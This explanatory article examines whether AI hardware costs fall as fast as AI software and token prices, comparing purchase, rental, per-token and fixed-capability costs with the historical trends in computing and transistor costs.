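# The cost of AI hardware and whether it falls as software costs do

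## What AI compute costs and how the cost is measured

AI compute is the arithmetic that specialised chips do to build and run AI models. Analysts now count chips of different speeds in units of the H100, a data-center chip that Nvidia, the leading seller, shipped in large numbers in 2023 and 2024. By May 2026 the world's stock of AI chips equalled about 20 million H100s, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to add to that stock.

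The price of getting a given result from an AI model has fallen several-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar has improved much more slowly, and renting a chip became more expensive in 2026. People disagree about whether hardware costs will eventually fall as software costs have. The disagreement is partly factual, but it also comes from unclear terms, since "the cost of AI" can refer to at least five prices and "software gets cheaper" can mean at least three things.

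### What an AI chip does

Running a language model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, describes Google's AI chip, the TPU, as basically a matrix multiplier attached to a stack of fast memory. This high-bandwidth memory (HBM) holds the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training. The chip copies them piece by piece into the multiplier and copies the results back to memory. A TPU v5p performs close to 500 trillion arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, a second.

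A companion chapter, *All About Rooflines*, lists three limits on any such machine: how fast it does arithmetic, how fast it moves data, and how much data it can store. The slowest part determines the overall speed. For a model with 200 billion parameters spread over 32 chips of an older TPU type, loading all the parameters from memory takes about 10 milliseconds. The chips must do this at every step of producing text, so no step can be shorter than that, however fast they do arithmetic. Operators therefore handle many requests in one batch, so that one load of the parameters serves all of them. The speed on a specification sheet is a maximum, and a buyer who cannot fill the batches pays more for each useful operation.

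Any figure for operations per dollar also depends on the precision of the operations counted. The TPU v5e performs 197 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 394 trillion on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise.

### Who buys, rents and sells

Nvidia, AMD and Huawei mainly sell chips to other companies. Google and Amazon design their own chips, pay manufacturers to make them, and use them in-house or rent them out. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

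OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best-known model developers, own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They instead rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long-term contracts. SpaceX, which develops its own models, also rents out capacity to Anthropic and Google. The developers sell the use of their models to businesses and the public, so money passes from user to developer to cloud company to chip seller, with a different price at each step.

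### Five prices

**The purchase price** is what a buyer pays for the chip. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 card, without the server, at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. For Google's and Amazon's chips, Epoch AI uses what the two companies pay their manufacturers, which makes those chips look cheaper than they would be to an outside buyer. Performance per dollar, the usual measure of hardware progress, is a chip's speed divided by its purchase price. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes that this measure excludes electricity, cooling and buildings.

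**The rental price** is what a customer pays to use one chip for one hour. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to *The Great GPU Shortage*, published by the semiconductor analysis firm SemiAnalysis. It rose even though the chip's purchase price had been slipping for two years. At $2.35 an hour, a $26,000 card rented continuously brings in its purchase price in about 15 months, not counting the cost of the server, power and building.

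AI chips have no single rental price at any moment. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in the same week of October 2026, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised rate was $3.53, nearly 30% higher. To account for this variation, SemiAnalysis averages prices from large clouds, smaller specialist clouds and marketplaces together with surveys of contracts, according to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

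**The price per token** is what a developer charges to process or generate a piece of text about three-quarters of an English word long. On Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, a million input tokens cost $8 and a million output tokens cost $40, both a fifth less than the previous version charged. A faster mode costs twice as much, and rereading stored text costs 20 cents per million tokens. Anthropic also offered half-price batch processing for the previous generation. A list price is a business decision, so it can change even when the hardware does not.

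**The cost of a training run** is what a developer spends on compute to build one model. The developer pays it once, however many people later use the model. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), this cost rises 3.5-fold a year for the most advanced models. It excludes much of the cost of development. In 2024, for example, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

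**The cost of a fixed result** is the lowest price, at a given date, of reaching a set score on a set test. It is also called the fixed-capability cost, in contrast to the frontier cost of building or running the best model of the day. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated it by multiplying the number of tokens a model used on a test by the lowest price per token that any seller charged for that model. For the models that offered the best value, the cost of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025.

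The number of tokens matters because newer "reasoning" models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 2,000 tokens to answer a question, so the answer costs two cents. A new model costs $5 per million tokens but uses 10,000, so its answer costs five cents, more than twice as much even though the price per token has halved. If both answers are right, the old model still sets the cost of the result at two cents.

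### Three ways in which software gets cheaper

The oldest meaning of falling software costs is that once a program exists, another copy costs almost nothing. This is true of copying the file that contains an AI model, but not of using the model, because every answer takes up chip time. The research firm Sacra reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its spending on compute and infrastructure, or about 58 cents of such spending for each dollar of revenue. Some of that money went on things other than serving customers, but a seller of ordinary packaged software has no comparable bill for each use.

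A chip's design is a file that can be copied cheaply, like software, and the design cost per chip falls as sales grow. But each additional chip still needs its own silicon, memory and assembly.

Another meaning is that better methods do the same job with less computation. Researchers call this algorithmic efficiency, which *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) defines as the compute budget needed to train or run a model at a given level of performance. The paper cites an early measurement by Hernandez and Brown, who found that between 2012 and 2019 better methods cut the computation needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier, by 97.7%, or a factor of more than 40.

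Better chip designs and manufacturing processes also provide more operations per dollar of hardware. An engineer can use a better method on chips that are already running, perhaps within days of its publication, but a better chip must be manufactured, bought and installed before it helps anyone.

People also call software cheaper when its quality rises at the same price, and the same reasoning applies to chips. Nvidia's recent GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, but it is roughly 200 times as powerful by Epoch AI's figures, so each operation costs far less.

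Rising quality is hard to express as a fall in price. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research and distinguishes efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of tasks it can do at all. Simpler models put all researchers on one scale, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than a renowned specialist. Tadepalli calls this implausible. By the same reasoning, a thousand runs of a weak AI model may not add up to one run of a strong one. When a new model does something no earlier model could, there is no earlier price to compare it with, so a fixed-capability trend can only begin with that model.

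### The cost identity

One equation ties hardware and software together:

cost of a result = operations needed × price per operation

Better methods reduce the number of operations needed, and better or cheaper chips reduce the price of each operation. Hernandez and Brown argued in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that because gains in hardware and algorithms multiply, a good account of AI progress should include both.

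In an invented example, a chip has a peak speed of one quadrillion (10^15) operations a second, its operator achieves half of that in practice, and it rents for $1.80 an hour. In an hour it performs 1.8 quintillion (1.8 × 10^18) operations, so a dollar buys one quintillion. A task that needs eight quintillion operations costs $8.

A year later, better methods do the task with two quintillion operations, and better chips perform two quintillion operations per dollar, so the task costs $1. Methods cut the cost by a factor of four and hardware by a factor of two, for a combined factor of eight. The percentages can't be added, because a 75% fall in operations and a 50% fall in the price of each reduce the cost by 87.5%. Each share can instead be measured in halvings, which add because they are logarithmic. Methods supplied two of the three halvings and hardware supplied one, so hardware accounts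 for a third of the fall.

If chips instead became scarce and the rent on the same chips doubled, a dollar would buy only half a quintillion operations. The task would cost $4, still half as much as the year before. AI can therefore get cheaper even as chips get more expensive, as long as methods improve faster than rents rise.

Two things complicate applying the identity to real prices. First, software can also lower the price per operation. If engineers raise the share of peak speed that a chip achieves from half to three-quarters, each dollar buys 50% more useful operations from the same machine. Second, prices include the seller's profit margin, which can shrink under competition. Gundlach and colleagues try to remove the margin by looking at open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Because many sellers can offer the same model, its price should stay near the cost of the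 chip time.

### Converting between rates

Sources report the same trend in different units. If performance per dollar grows by a factor g each year, then

doubling time in years = ln 2 ÷ ln g

yearly fall in price per operation = 1 − 1/g

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' operations per dollar have grown by 49% a year since 2023 after adjusting for inflation, or 45% in ordinary dollars. At the inflation-adjusted rate, the annual growth factor g is 1.49, operations per dollar double every 1.7 years, and the price per operation falls by 33% a year (1 − 1/1.49).

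| Yearly factor | Doubling time | Yearly price fall | Powers of ten per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7.3 years | 9% | 0.04 |
| 1.49 | 1.7 years | 33% | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1 year | 50% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 67% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 5.2 months | 80% | 0.70 |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 90% | 1.00 |

A yearly price fall of 33%, or a factor of 1.49, compounds to a factor of about 7 over five years, while a yearly fall of 80%, or a factor of 5, compounds to more than 3,000.

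The identity and the conversions also allow a rough check on published trends. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in frontier training runs grows fivefold a year and their cost 3.5-fold. If both trends describe the same models, the price per operation fell by about 30% a year, close to the 33% from chip sales.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Forecasts of hardware costs usually rest on one of two rules. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip was doubling every year. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, expected the manufacturing cost per component to fall to a tenth within five years, or by about 37% a year. Economists have since stretched the name to cover any technology whose cost falls by a steady share each year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in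 *How predictable is technological progress?*, write this general form of Moore's law as

p(t) = p(0) × e^(μt)

where p(t) is the cost in year t and μ is the yearly rate of change, a negative number when the technology is improving. A fall of 33% a year corresponds to a μ of about −0.40.

Wright's law dates from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft production. Here cost depends on how many units manufacturers have ever made, and it falls by a constant share each time that total doubles:

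c(x) = c(1) × x^ω

where x is cumulative output, c(1) is the cost of the first unit and ω is again negative. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, use the same relation in logarithms, where it becomes a straight line. Space launch is a recent example. In *From Sputnik to Starship*, each 1% increase in the total payload ever launched goes with a 0.34% fall in the cost per kilogram. With ω at −0.34, a doubling of the total cuts the cost by about 21%.

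Moore's law holds that costs fall at a steady rate over time, regardless of what producers do, while Wright's law ties the fall to cumulative output. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) explains that Wright's law is often read as "learning by doing", with cumulative output as a proxy for accumulated effort. If cumulative output grows by the same percentage every year, the two laws predict the same costs, so past data cannot distinguish them. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has lately been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth slowed sharply, the price per operation would fall at the same rate as before under Moore's law but more slowly under Wright's.

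## The view that AI costs fall as fast as software costs, or faster

The most optimistic forecasters track the price of getting a result from AI instead of the price of a chip. They say a given level of AI capability gets about ten times cheaper every year, and that buyers can plan on that rate without knowing how much of it comes from hardware. Most of these forecasters sell AI, sell chips or invest in companies that do.

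### Altman, Andreessen Horowitz and ARK

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations* that the cost of using a given level of AI "falls about 10x every 12 months", and that lower prices lead to much more use. He called this fall in cost "unbelievably stronger" than Moore's law, which he gave as a doubling every 18 months (about 1.6-fold a year).

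His example shows that prices fell, but it is weaker support for the size of the fall he claimed. He wrote that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. In Epoch AI's price data, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and GPT-4o cost $7.50, a fivefold fall. The smaller GPT-4o mini cost $0.26, which is much closer to a 150-fold fall. At a yearly rate, the fall to GPT-4o is about fourfold and the fall to GPT-4o mini is about fortyfold.

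Altman made his case for cheap hardware four months later, in *The Gentle Singularity*. He imagined robots that run mines, trucks and factories and build more robots, chip plants and data centers. The cost of intelligence would then approach the cost of electricity. He gave no date for this change, and it depends on automation that did not exist when he wrote. He put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, so at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a dollar of electricity would cover about 29,000 queries. OpenAI sells the use of its models and needs investors to pay for data centers. Altman also wrote in the February essay that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

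The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had found the same tenfold rate in November 2024. In *Welcome to LLMflation*, Appenzeller (2024) identified the cheapest model each month that scored at least 42 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In November 2021 only GPT-3 reached that score, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later the cheapest was Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model from Meta that the hosting company Together.ai sold for $0.06, a thousandth of the price. For a score of 83, which GPT-4 first reached in March 2023, the price fell 62-fold in about 20 months, or roughly twelvefold a year.

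Appenzeller gives six causes:

- Chips deliver more performance per dollar.
- Models run on 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers.
- Better software needs less computation and moves less data.
- Smaller models, trained on more text, match older large ones. A model with one billion parameters beat one with 175 billion from three years before.
- Developers have learned to tune models better after the main training run.
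- Sellers of open-weight models compete, which squeezes profit margins.

Only the first of the six factors is clearly about hardware, though 4-bit numbers also need chips built for them. Appenzeller expects rapid progress on some of the six but is less sure about others, such as the move to shorter numbers, and warns that the fall in costs may slow. The length of the numbers has already been halved twice, from 16 bits to 4, and two more halvings would leave a single bit. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, and cheap AI makes more of their products viable.

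ARK Invest, a fund manager that buys shares in technology companies, applies Wright's law to the cost of training AI models. If cumulative AI computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of chip sales, it would double about 1.3 times a year. If each doubling cut costs by 21%, as in space launch, costs would fall by 27% a year. To match Altman's tenfold fall, each doubling would have to cut costs by about 82%. A forecast that steep must therefore include gains from better methods as well as cheaper chips. ARK earns fees on funds that gain when investors expect AI to become cheap and widespread.

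### What the price studies found

Epoch AI checked the trend on more tests in 2025 and found even faster falls. Its researchers matched prices to scores on six tests: one of general knowledge, one of PhD-level science, two of mathematics, one of coding, and a ranking in which people compare chatbots' answers. Each time a new model beat all earlier ones on a test, its score became a threshold. For each threshold, they went through the models in order of release and kept every model that reached it at a lower price than any before. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of those prices to get the yearly fall, and reported the line only if it had at least four points.

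For GPT-4's score on the science questions, the cheapest models were these:

| Date | Model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The fitted line falls 40-fold a year, while the first and last prices alone give a fall of about 27-fold a year. Most of the fall came in the six months from November 2023 to May 2024, and the price hardly changed over the next seven months. The threshold is also low, since GPT-4 got 33% of the questions right and guessing among the four options would get 25%.

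Across all tests and thresholds, costs fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The fastest falls began after January 2024. When the researchers used only data from after that date, the median rose to 200-fold, but they cautioned that such rates might not last.

The study contains only 36 distinct prices. Developers may have trained on test questions, which raises scores without making a model more useful. The researchers also left out reasoning models, whose long answers make the price per token a misleading guide. For the other models, they found that the cost of taking a whole test had mostly fallen as fast as the price per token. In the worst case, the cost of the test fell 200-fold a year while the token price fell 400-fold. They did not model what caused prices to fall, though they looked for shrinking profit margins and found no clear evidence of them.

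Epoch AI has since repeated the exercise, including reasoning models and counting cost per question. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that costs fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, across five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on the PhD-level science test for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004, a 725-fold fall. Roodman (2026) reports in *The plunging price of thought* that electricity, computing, batteries and DNA sequencing never got cheaper that fast.

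Prices fall much faster when an ability is new. The price of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a score can briefly charge a premium, until competitors force the price down. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins.

Two economists' studies of list prices found much slower declines. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du 2026) tracks prices from $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. That is a 600-fold fall, or about fourfold a year, and it understates the gain because the later model is far better. Du also splits models into price tiers. Prices halved every 1.10 years among economy models and every 1.55 years among mid-priced ones. The estimate for flagships is 3.59 years, but time explains only 3%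 of the variation in their prices.

Du's tiers make the flagship result hard to interpret. A flagship is any model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so a model that becomes cheap drops out of the group, which limits how far the group's prices can fall. Du also applies the tiers inconsistently, naming GPT-4 as a flagship in one place and using its $30 price as the start of the mid-tier trend in another. The flagship estimate is based on only 12 prices. Still, it fits the common observation that the newest models stay expensive while older abilities get cheap.

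Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used far more data, combining 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models with 4,605 test scores. The price of the same model fell only about 10% a year over 2025 and 2026. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by about half each year. That estimate is sensitive to the choice of tests. Leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of models, but it shifted the yearly rate by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the estimate.

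| Source | What it tracks | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller | Cheapest model at a fixed score | about 10-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Cheapest model at a fixed score | 9- to 900-fold, median 50 |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest cost per question at a fixed score | 13-fold |
| Du | Economy, mid-priced and flagship tiers | 1.9-, 1.6- and 1.2-fold |
| Zhu | Posted prices, adjusted for quality | 2.1-fold |
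| Zhu | The same model over time | 1.1-fold |

The studies disagree mostly because they track different prices. The high figures apply to a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, while a buyer who stays with one model sees almost no fall in price. Altman's tenfold rate is a fair estimate of how fast the lowest price for a fixed test score falls, but a poor one for the average market price.

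### List prices in 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices faster than the long-run trend. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the changes. Prices are per million tokens, and "stored text" is earlier conversation that the model rereads.

| Model | Released | Input | Output | Stored text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | June | $1.00 | $6.00 | $0.10 |
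| GPT-6 Luna | September | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June | $5.00 | $30.00 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | $5.00 | $25.00 | $0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | $10.00 | $50.00 | $1.00 |

OpenAI's small model became at least ten times cheaper in three months. A coding agent rereads the whole conversation at every turn, and this rereading is billed at the price of stored text. Woolf puts it at 96% to 99% of the agent's token spending, so a 75% cut in that price reduces the bill by 70% or more.

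Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, cites data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending, showing that the effective price firms paid per token also fell, by 41% between March and September. Renting an H100 became more expensive over roughly the same year, so cheaper chip time on existing hardware can't explain the drop.

Competition explains part of the fall in prices. In July, *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war* (Chang, 2026) reported that Altman was considering a 75% price cut for OpenAI's flagship to counter Claude and cheap Chinese models. A seller can make such a cut by accepting a lower margin or even a loss. Nils Lehr commented on Roodman and Bye's article that if investors cover AI companies' losses, falling prices partly reflect a subsidy. But at least one cut followed a fall in cost. Anthropic stated that Opus 5.5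 "requires less compute to serve than Opus 5" and that its price reflects this.

### Why buyers might expect the combined curve to continue

The argument from these prices to a forecast has five steps:

1. By the cost identity, a buyer of results gains as much from needing fewer operations as from cheaper ones.
2. Engineers improve chips, models and serving software (the programs that run a finished model for many users) at the same time, and the gains multiply.
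3. Some gains appear only when all three fit together, so a measure of the chip alone misses them.
4. Competition passes the gains on to buyers.
5. The combined price has fallen about tenfold a year since 2021, so buyers should expect it to keep falling at about that rate.

Nvidia has published the most detailed case for the third step. In April 2026 Nvidia compared two generations of its hardware, Hopper and the newer Blackwell, on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. It used this formula:

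cost per million tokens = hourly cost of a chip ÷ tokens produced per hour × 1,000,000

In this comparison, a Hopper H200 costs $1.41 an hour and produces 90 tokens a second, so a million tokens cost about $4.20. A chip in the GB300 NVL72, a Blackwell system, costs $2.65 an hour and produces 6,000 tokens a second, so a million tokens cost $0.12. The newer chip's cost per token is 35 times lower, although it offers only twice as many operations per dollar.

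The remaining factor of about 17 comes from how well the chip, model and software work together. DeepSeek-R1 is a "mixture of experts", a model made of many specialised parts that uses only a few of them for each token. Du notes that a closely related DeepSeek model activates 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, which cuts computation 18-fold. Operators spread the parts over many chips, which must constantly exchange data. The GB300 system connects 72 chips with very fast links, so they spend less time waiting for data. It can also use 4-bit numbers if the serving software supports them and the model stays accurate at that precision.

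Software can keep lowering costs after the hardware is installed. Nvidia reports that changes to its serving software cut Blackwell's cost per token to a fifth within two months of launch, on the same machines. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the next generation, Vera Rubin, would deliver about ten times Blackwell's output per watt. SoftwareSeni's *Inference Economics* notes that the tenfold figure assumes full use of the chips, 4-bit numbers and ideal batching.

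The 35-fold figure is also close to a best case. Elsewhere Nvidia gives it as "up to" 35-fold and limits it to agents that need fast responses. The company also warns that output collapses unless every optimisation is working. The $1.41 for an H200 is far below the $2.35 that customers were paying for the older H100 in March 2026, so it looks more like an owner's cost than a renter's price. Nvidia also has a reason to prefer cost per token as a measure, since its new chips cost about twice as much per hour as the old ones but look cheap per token.

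Nvidia's comparison supports the claim that operations per dollar can understate what a new system does for a buyer. It gives much weaker support to the forecast in the last step. Developers can shrink a model or use fewer bits per number only so many times, and fast links help most when the old system was badly suited to the model. Roodman and Bye's finding that the fall slows with age also casts doubt on the forecast. The tenfold rate can continue only if researchers keep finding gains of similar size or buyers keep shifting their attention to newer abilities whose prices have just begun to fall.

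### The objection about hardware, and the reply

Even a reliable tenfold yearly fall in token prices would not reveal how hardware costs are changing. If operations per dollar grow 1.49-fold a year, the recent rate for chip sales, changes in methods and margins must supply the other 6.7-fold. If chip rents double instead, they must supply 20-fold. A buyer of AI answers sees the same tenfold fall in both cases, but a company buying or renting chips sees its costs fall in the first and rise in the second. Du attributes none of the fall in token prices to chips. Predicting the cost of a data center from token prices therefore assumes that hardware costs fall at the same rate, which is the point in dispute.

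Supporters of this view reply that buyers pay only the combined price of hardware and software. Nvidia calls the cost of compute and operations per dollar "merely input metrics", and says that judging a business by them is like optimising its inputs when it runs on its output. A firm that uses AI to sort its email has no reason to care whether the price fell because of a better chip or a smaller model.

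This answer is good for a customer with a fixed task and the freedom to switch models, but weaker for customers whose use of AI keeps changing. Zhu found that the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price of each token fell. Altman himself called token costs "a huge issue" in June 2026, according to Morales (2026) in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman admits AI token costs are becoming*. Woolf cites figures from Vercel, a company that routes customers' requests to many models, showing that its cost per token fell by 57% between April and October while total spending rose.

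## The view that chips follow a slower curve of their own

Economists who study computing, and many chip engineers, expect hardware costs to fall at their own rate, more slowly than software costs. They think the cost of an operation falls only as fast as manufacturers can get more useful work out of a piece of silicon, and those gains have never come close to tenfold a year. Some of them think the fall has already slowed.

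### A century and a half of cheaper computing

The longest record of computing costs, in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007), runs from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. Nordhaus gathered data on 253 devices and compared each one's speed with that of a person working by hand, who needs about 7 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. He then divided the cost of owning and running each device by its relative speed. Adjusted for inflation, computing in 2006 cost about one seven-trillionth of what it had cost in 1850.

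Almost all of that fall came after the mid-1940s. Nordhaus gives logarithmic rates, which correspond to these ordinary percentages:

| Period | Yearly fall in the cost of computing |
|---|---|
| Before 1945 | under 1% |
| 1945–1955 | 36% |
| 1955–1965 | 35% |
| 1965–1975 | 30% |
| 1975–1985 | 19% |
| 1985–1995 | 52% |
| 1995–2006 | 46% |

The cost of computing was falling fast before the microchip existed. Engineers went from relays to vacuum tubes, then to single transistors and then to chips, so the trend did not depend on any one technology. The pace varied, and the slowest postwar decade came just before the fastest. But even in the fastest decade, a dollar bought only 2.1 times as much computing each year as it had the year before.

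Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the series to 2022. For CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run ordinary programs, they found that the cost of computing fell about 36% a year from 2000 to 2005, 19% a year over the next decade, and only 3% a year after 2015. The last figure is an average of four benchmarks and depends heavily on one of them, on which the cost rose about 15% a year. Without that benchmark, the cost fell about 9% a year.

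The decline in cost also slowed for graphics processors (GPUs), but by less. Nvidia adapted these chips for AI, and they are now the type that matters most for it. Their cost per operation fell about 28% a year until 2015 and 17% a year from then to 2022.

### Moore's forecast and the cost of a transistor

Moore's 1965 article was about cost as much as size. Putting more components on a chip spread the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but it also raised the chance that a fault would ruin the whole chip. The cost per component was therefore lowest at a certain number of components. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965 and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he extrapolated from only five data points, from 1959 to 1964.

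Flamm (2017), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, explains how denser chips became cheaper ones with a simple identity:

cost per transistor = processing cost per unit of silicon area × area per transistor

Manufacturers improve their processes in generations, or nodes, which they label in nanometers. Each new generation used to make the smallest feature on a chip 30% narrower, which halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Processing a given area of silicon became somewhat more expensive each time, but occasional moves to larger wafers (the silicon discs on which many chips are made at once) brought the cost per area back down.

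The cost per area of a chip stayed roughly steady, so a new generation every three years cut the cost of a transistor by 21% a year. In the mid-1990s the industry sped up to a new generation every two years, which raised the annual decline to almost 30%.

Both parts of this arrangement later weakened. Chipmakers last moved to larger wafers around 2002. Intel had expected to use the next size by about 2012, but the industry never adopted it. New generations also came less often. Intel introduced one every two years until 2014, but the next took five.

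### Why smaller transistors stopped running faster

Until the mid-2000s, buyers got more than cheaper transistors from each generation. The transistors were also faster, and the chip as a whole ran no hotter. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM. It follows from the power that a transistor uses when it switches:

power ∝ C × V² × f

Here C is the capacitance (how much charge the circuit must move for each volt), V is the voltage and f is the number of switches per second. Shrinking every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its size also multiplies C by 0.7. If the designer lowers V by the same factor, the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as fast and still use about half the power (0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.5). Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the heat per unit of area stays the same.

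The voltage stopped falling because a transistor is a switch, and one that turns on at a very low voltage never turns fully off, so it leaks current all the time. Holt (2016), then Intel's head of manufacturing, explains in *Moore's Law* that physics limits how sharply an ordinary silicon transistor can turn off. Below about half a volt, designers must accept either slow transistors or too much leakage.

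Once the voltage is fixed, doubling the transistors in the same area and running them 1.4 times as fast doubles the heat. Even at the same speed, the heat rises by about 40% each generation. Coyle and Hampton date the end of Dennard scaling to around 2004, after which processor clock speeds stalled.

### Parallel and specialized chips

Designers responded by using the extra transistors to do more things at once. They first put several processor cores on each chip, which helps only with programs that divide into independent parts. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster. AI relies mainly on matrix multiplication, which divides very well, so chips with thousands of small arithmetic units suit it.

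Specialized chips also waste less. A CPU spends much of its circuitry on fetching instructions and deciding what to do next. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu note in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) that GPUs, and later Google's TPUs, let many arithmetic units share this control circuitry. In exchange, the chips are useful for fewer kinds of work.

Such a gain is large, but designers can make it only once, because there is a limited amount of waste to remove. Ho and colleagues estimate how much remains in Nvidia's H100. The chip has 80 billion transistors, or about 148,000 for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle. If a third of them serve those operations, each operation uses about 49,000, while a bare 16-bit multiplier needs roughly 4,800. Removing all the overhead could therefore increase 16-bit arithmetic by at most about ten times with the same number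 of transistors. Real chips will gain less, since they need some control circuitry.

Using shorter numbers brings another gain of the same kind. The size of a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits, so going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks it about 16-fold. Few such steps are left, as Appenzeller's count of the remaining halvings implied.

Moving data also takes energy, which more efficient arithmetic doesn't reduce. In the typical figures that Ho and colleagues collected, a 16-bit operation uses about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while reading one bit from a separate memory chip uses about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number can thus take some 500 times as much energy as calculating with it. Designers can reduce the energy spent on fetching by reusing each number many times once it is on the chip.

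### Whether transistors still get cheaper

Many in the industry believe that the cost of a transistor stopped falling with the 28-nanometer generation, which went into mass production around 2012. Milind Shah of Google said in a talk at a 2023 engineering conference that the usual reduction to 0.7 of the previous cost "stalled at 28 nm and remains flat gen over gen". Or-Bach, who quotes Shah, predicted this in 2014, and his company develops three-dimensional chips as an alternative to shrinking. He adds that the cells of SRAM, the fast memory on the processor, stopped shrinking at the 5-nanometer generation.

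More recent estimates show the cost per transistor rising. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) models a large AI chip made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced processors. It estimates that a billion transistors cost about $5.40 on TSMC's N5 process and about $11 on its newest, A16. Bajarin is more confident that the cost is rising than he is about its level, which he puts anywhere from the high single digits to the low teens in dollars. He attributes the increase to more expensive factories and the large share of big chips that come out faulty.

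Intel disagreed for years. Holt showed that its cost per transistor was still falling at 14 nanometers. He wrote that processing a given area of silicon had become much more expensive, but that Intel had made up for it by increasing transistor density faster than before. The other side's evidence was also open to doubt. In a 2015 talk, Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM pointed out that the graphs of rising costs all came from one consultancy's model, according to a report by Cadence, which sells chip-design software.

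Intel's figures also have problems. In 2012 the company told investors that its cost per transistor had fallen by about 30% a year in the mid-2000s and by 18% a year more recently. In 2015 it revised the falls for the same years to between 12% and 18%, which made its latest generation look like an improvement instead of a slowdown. Intel also sold enormous numbers of each design, so fixed costs added much less to the cost of each chip than they do for smaller producers.

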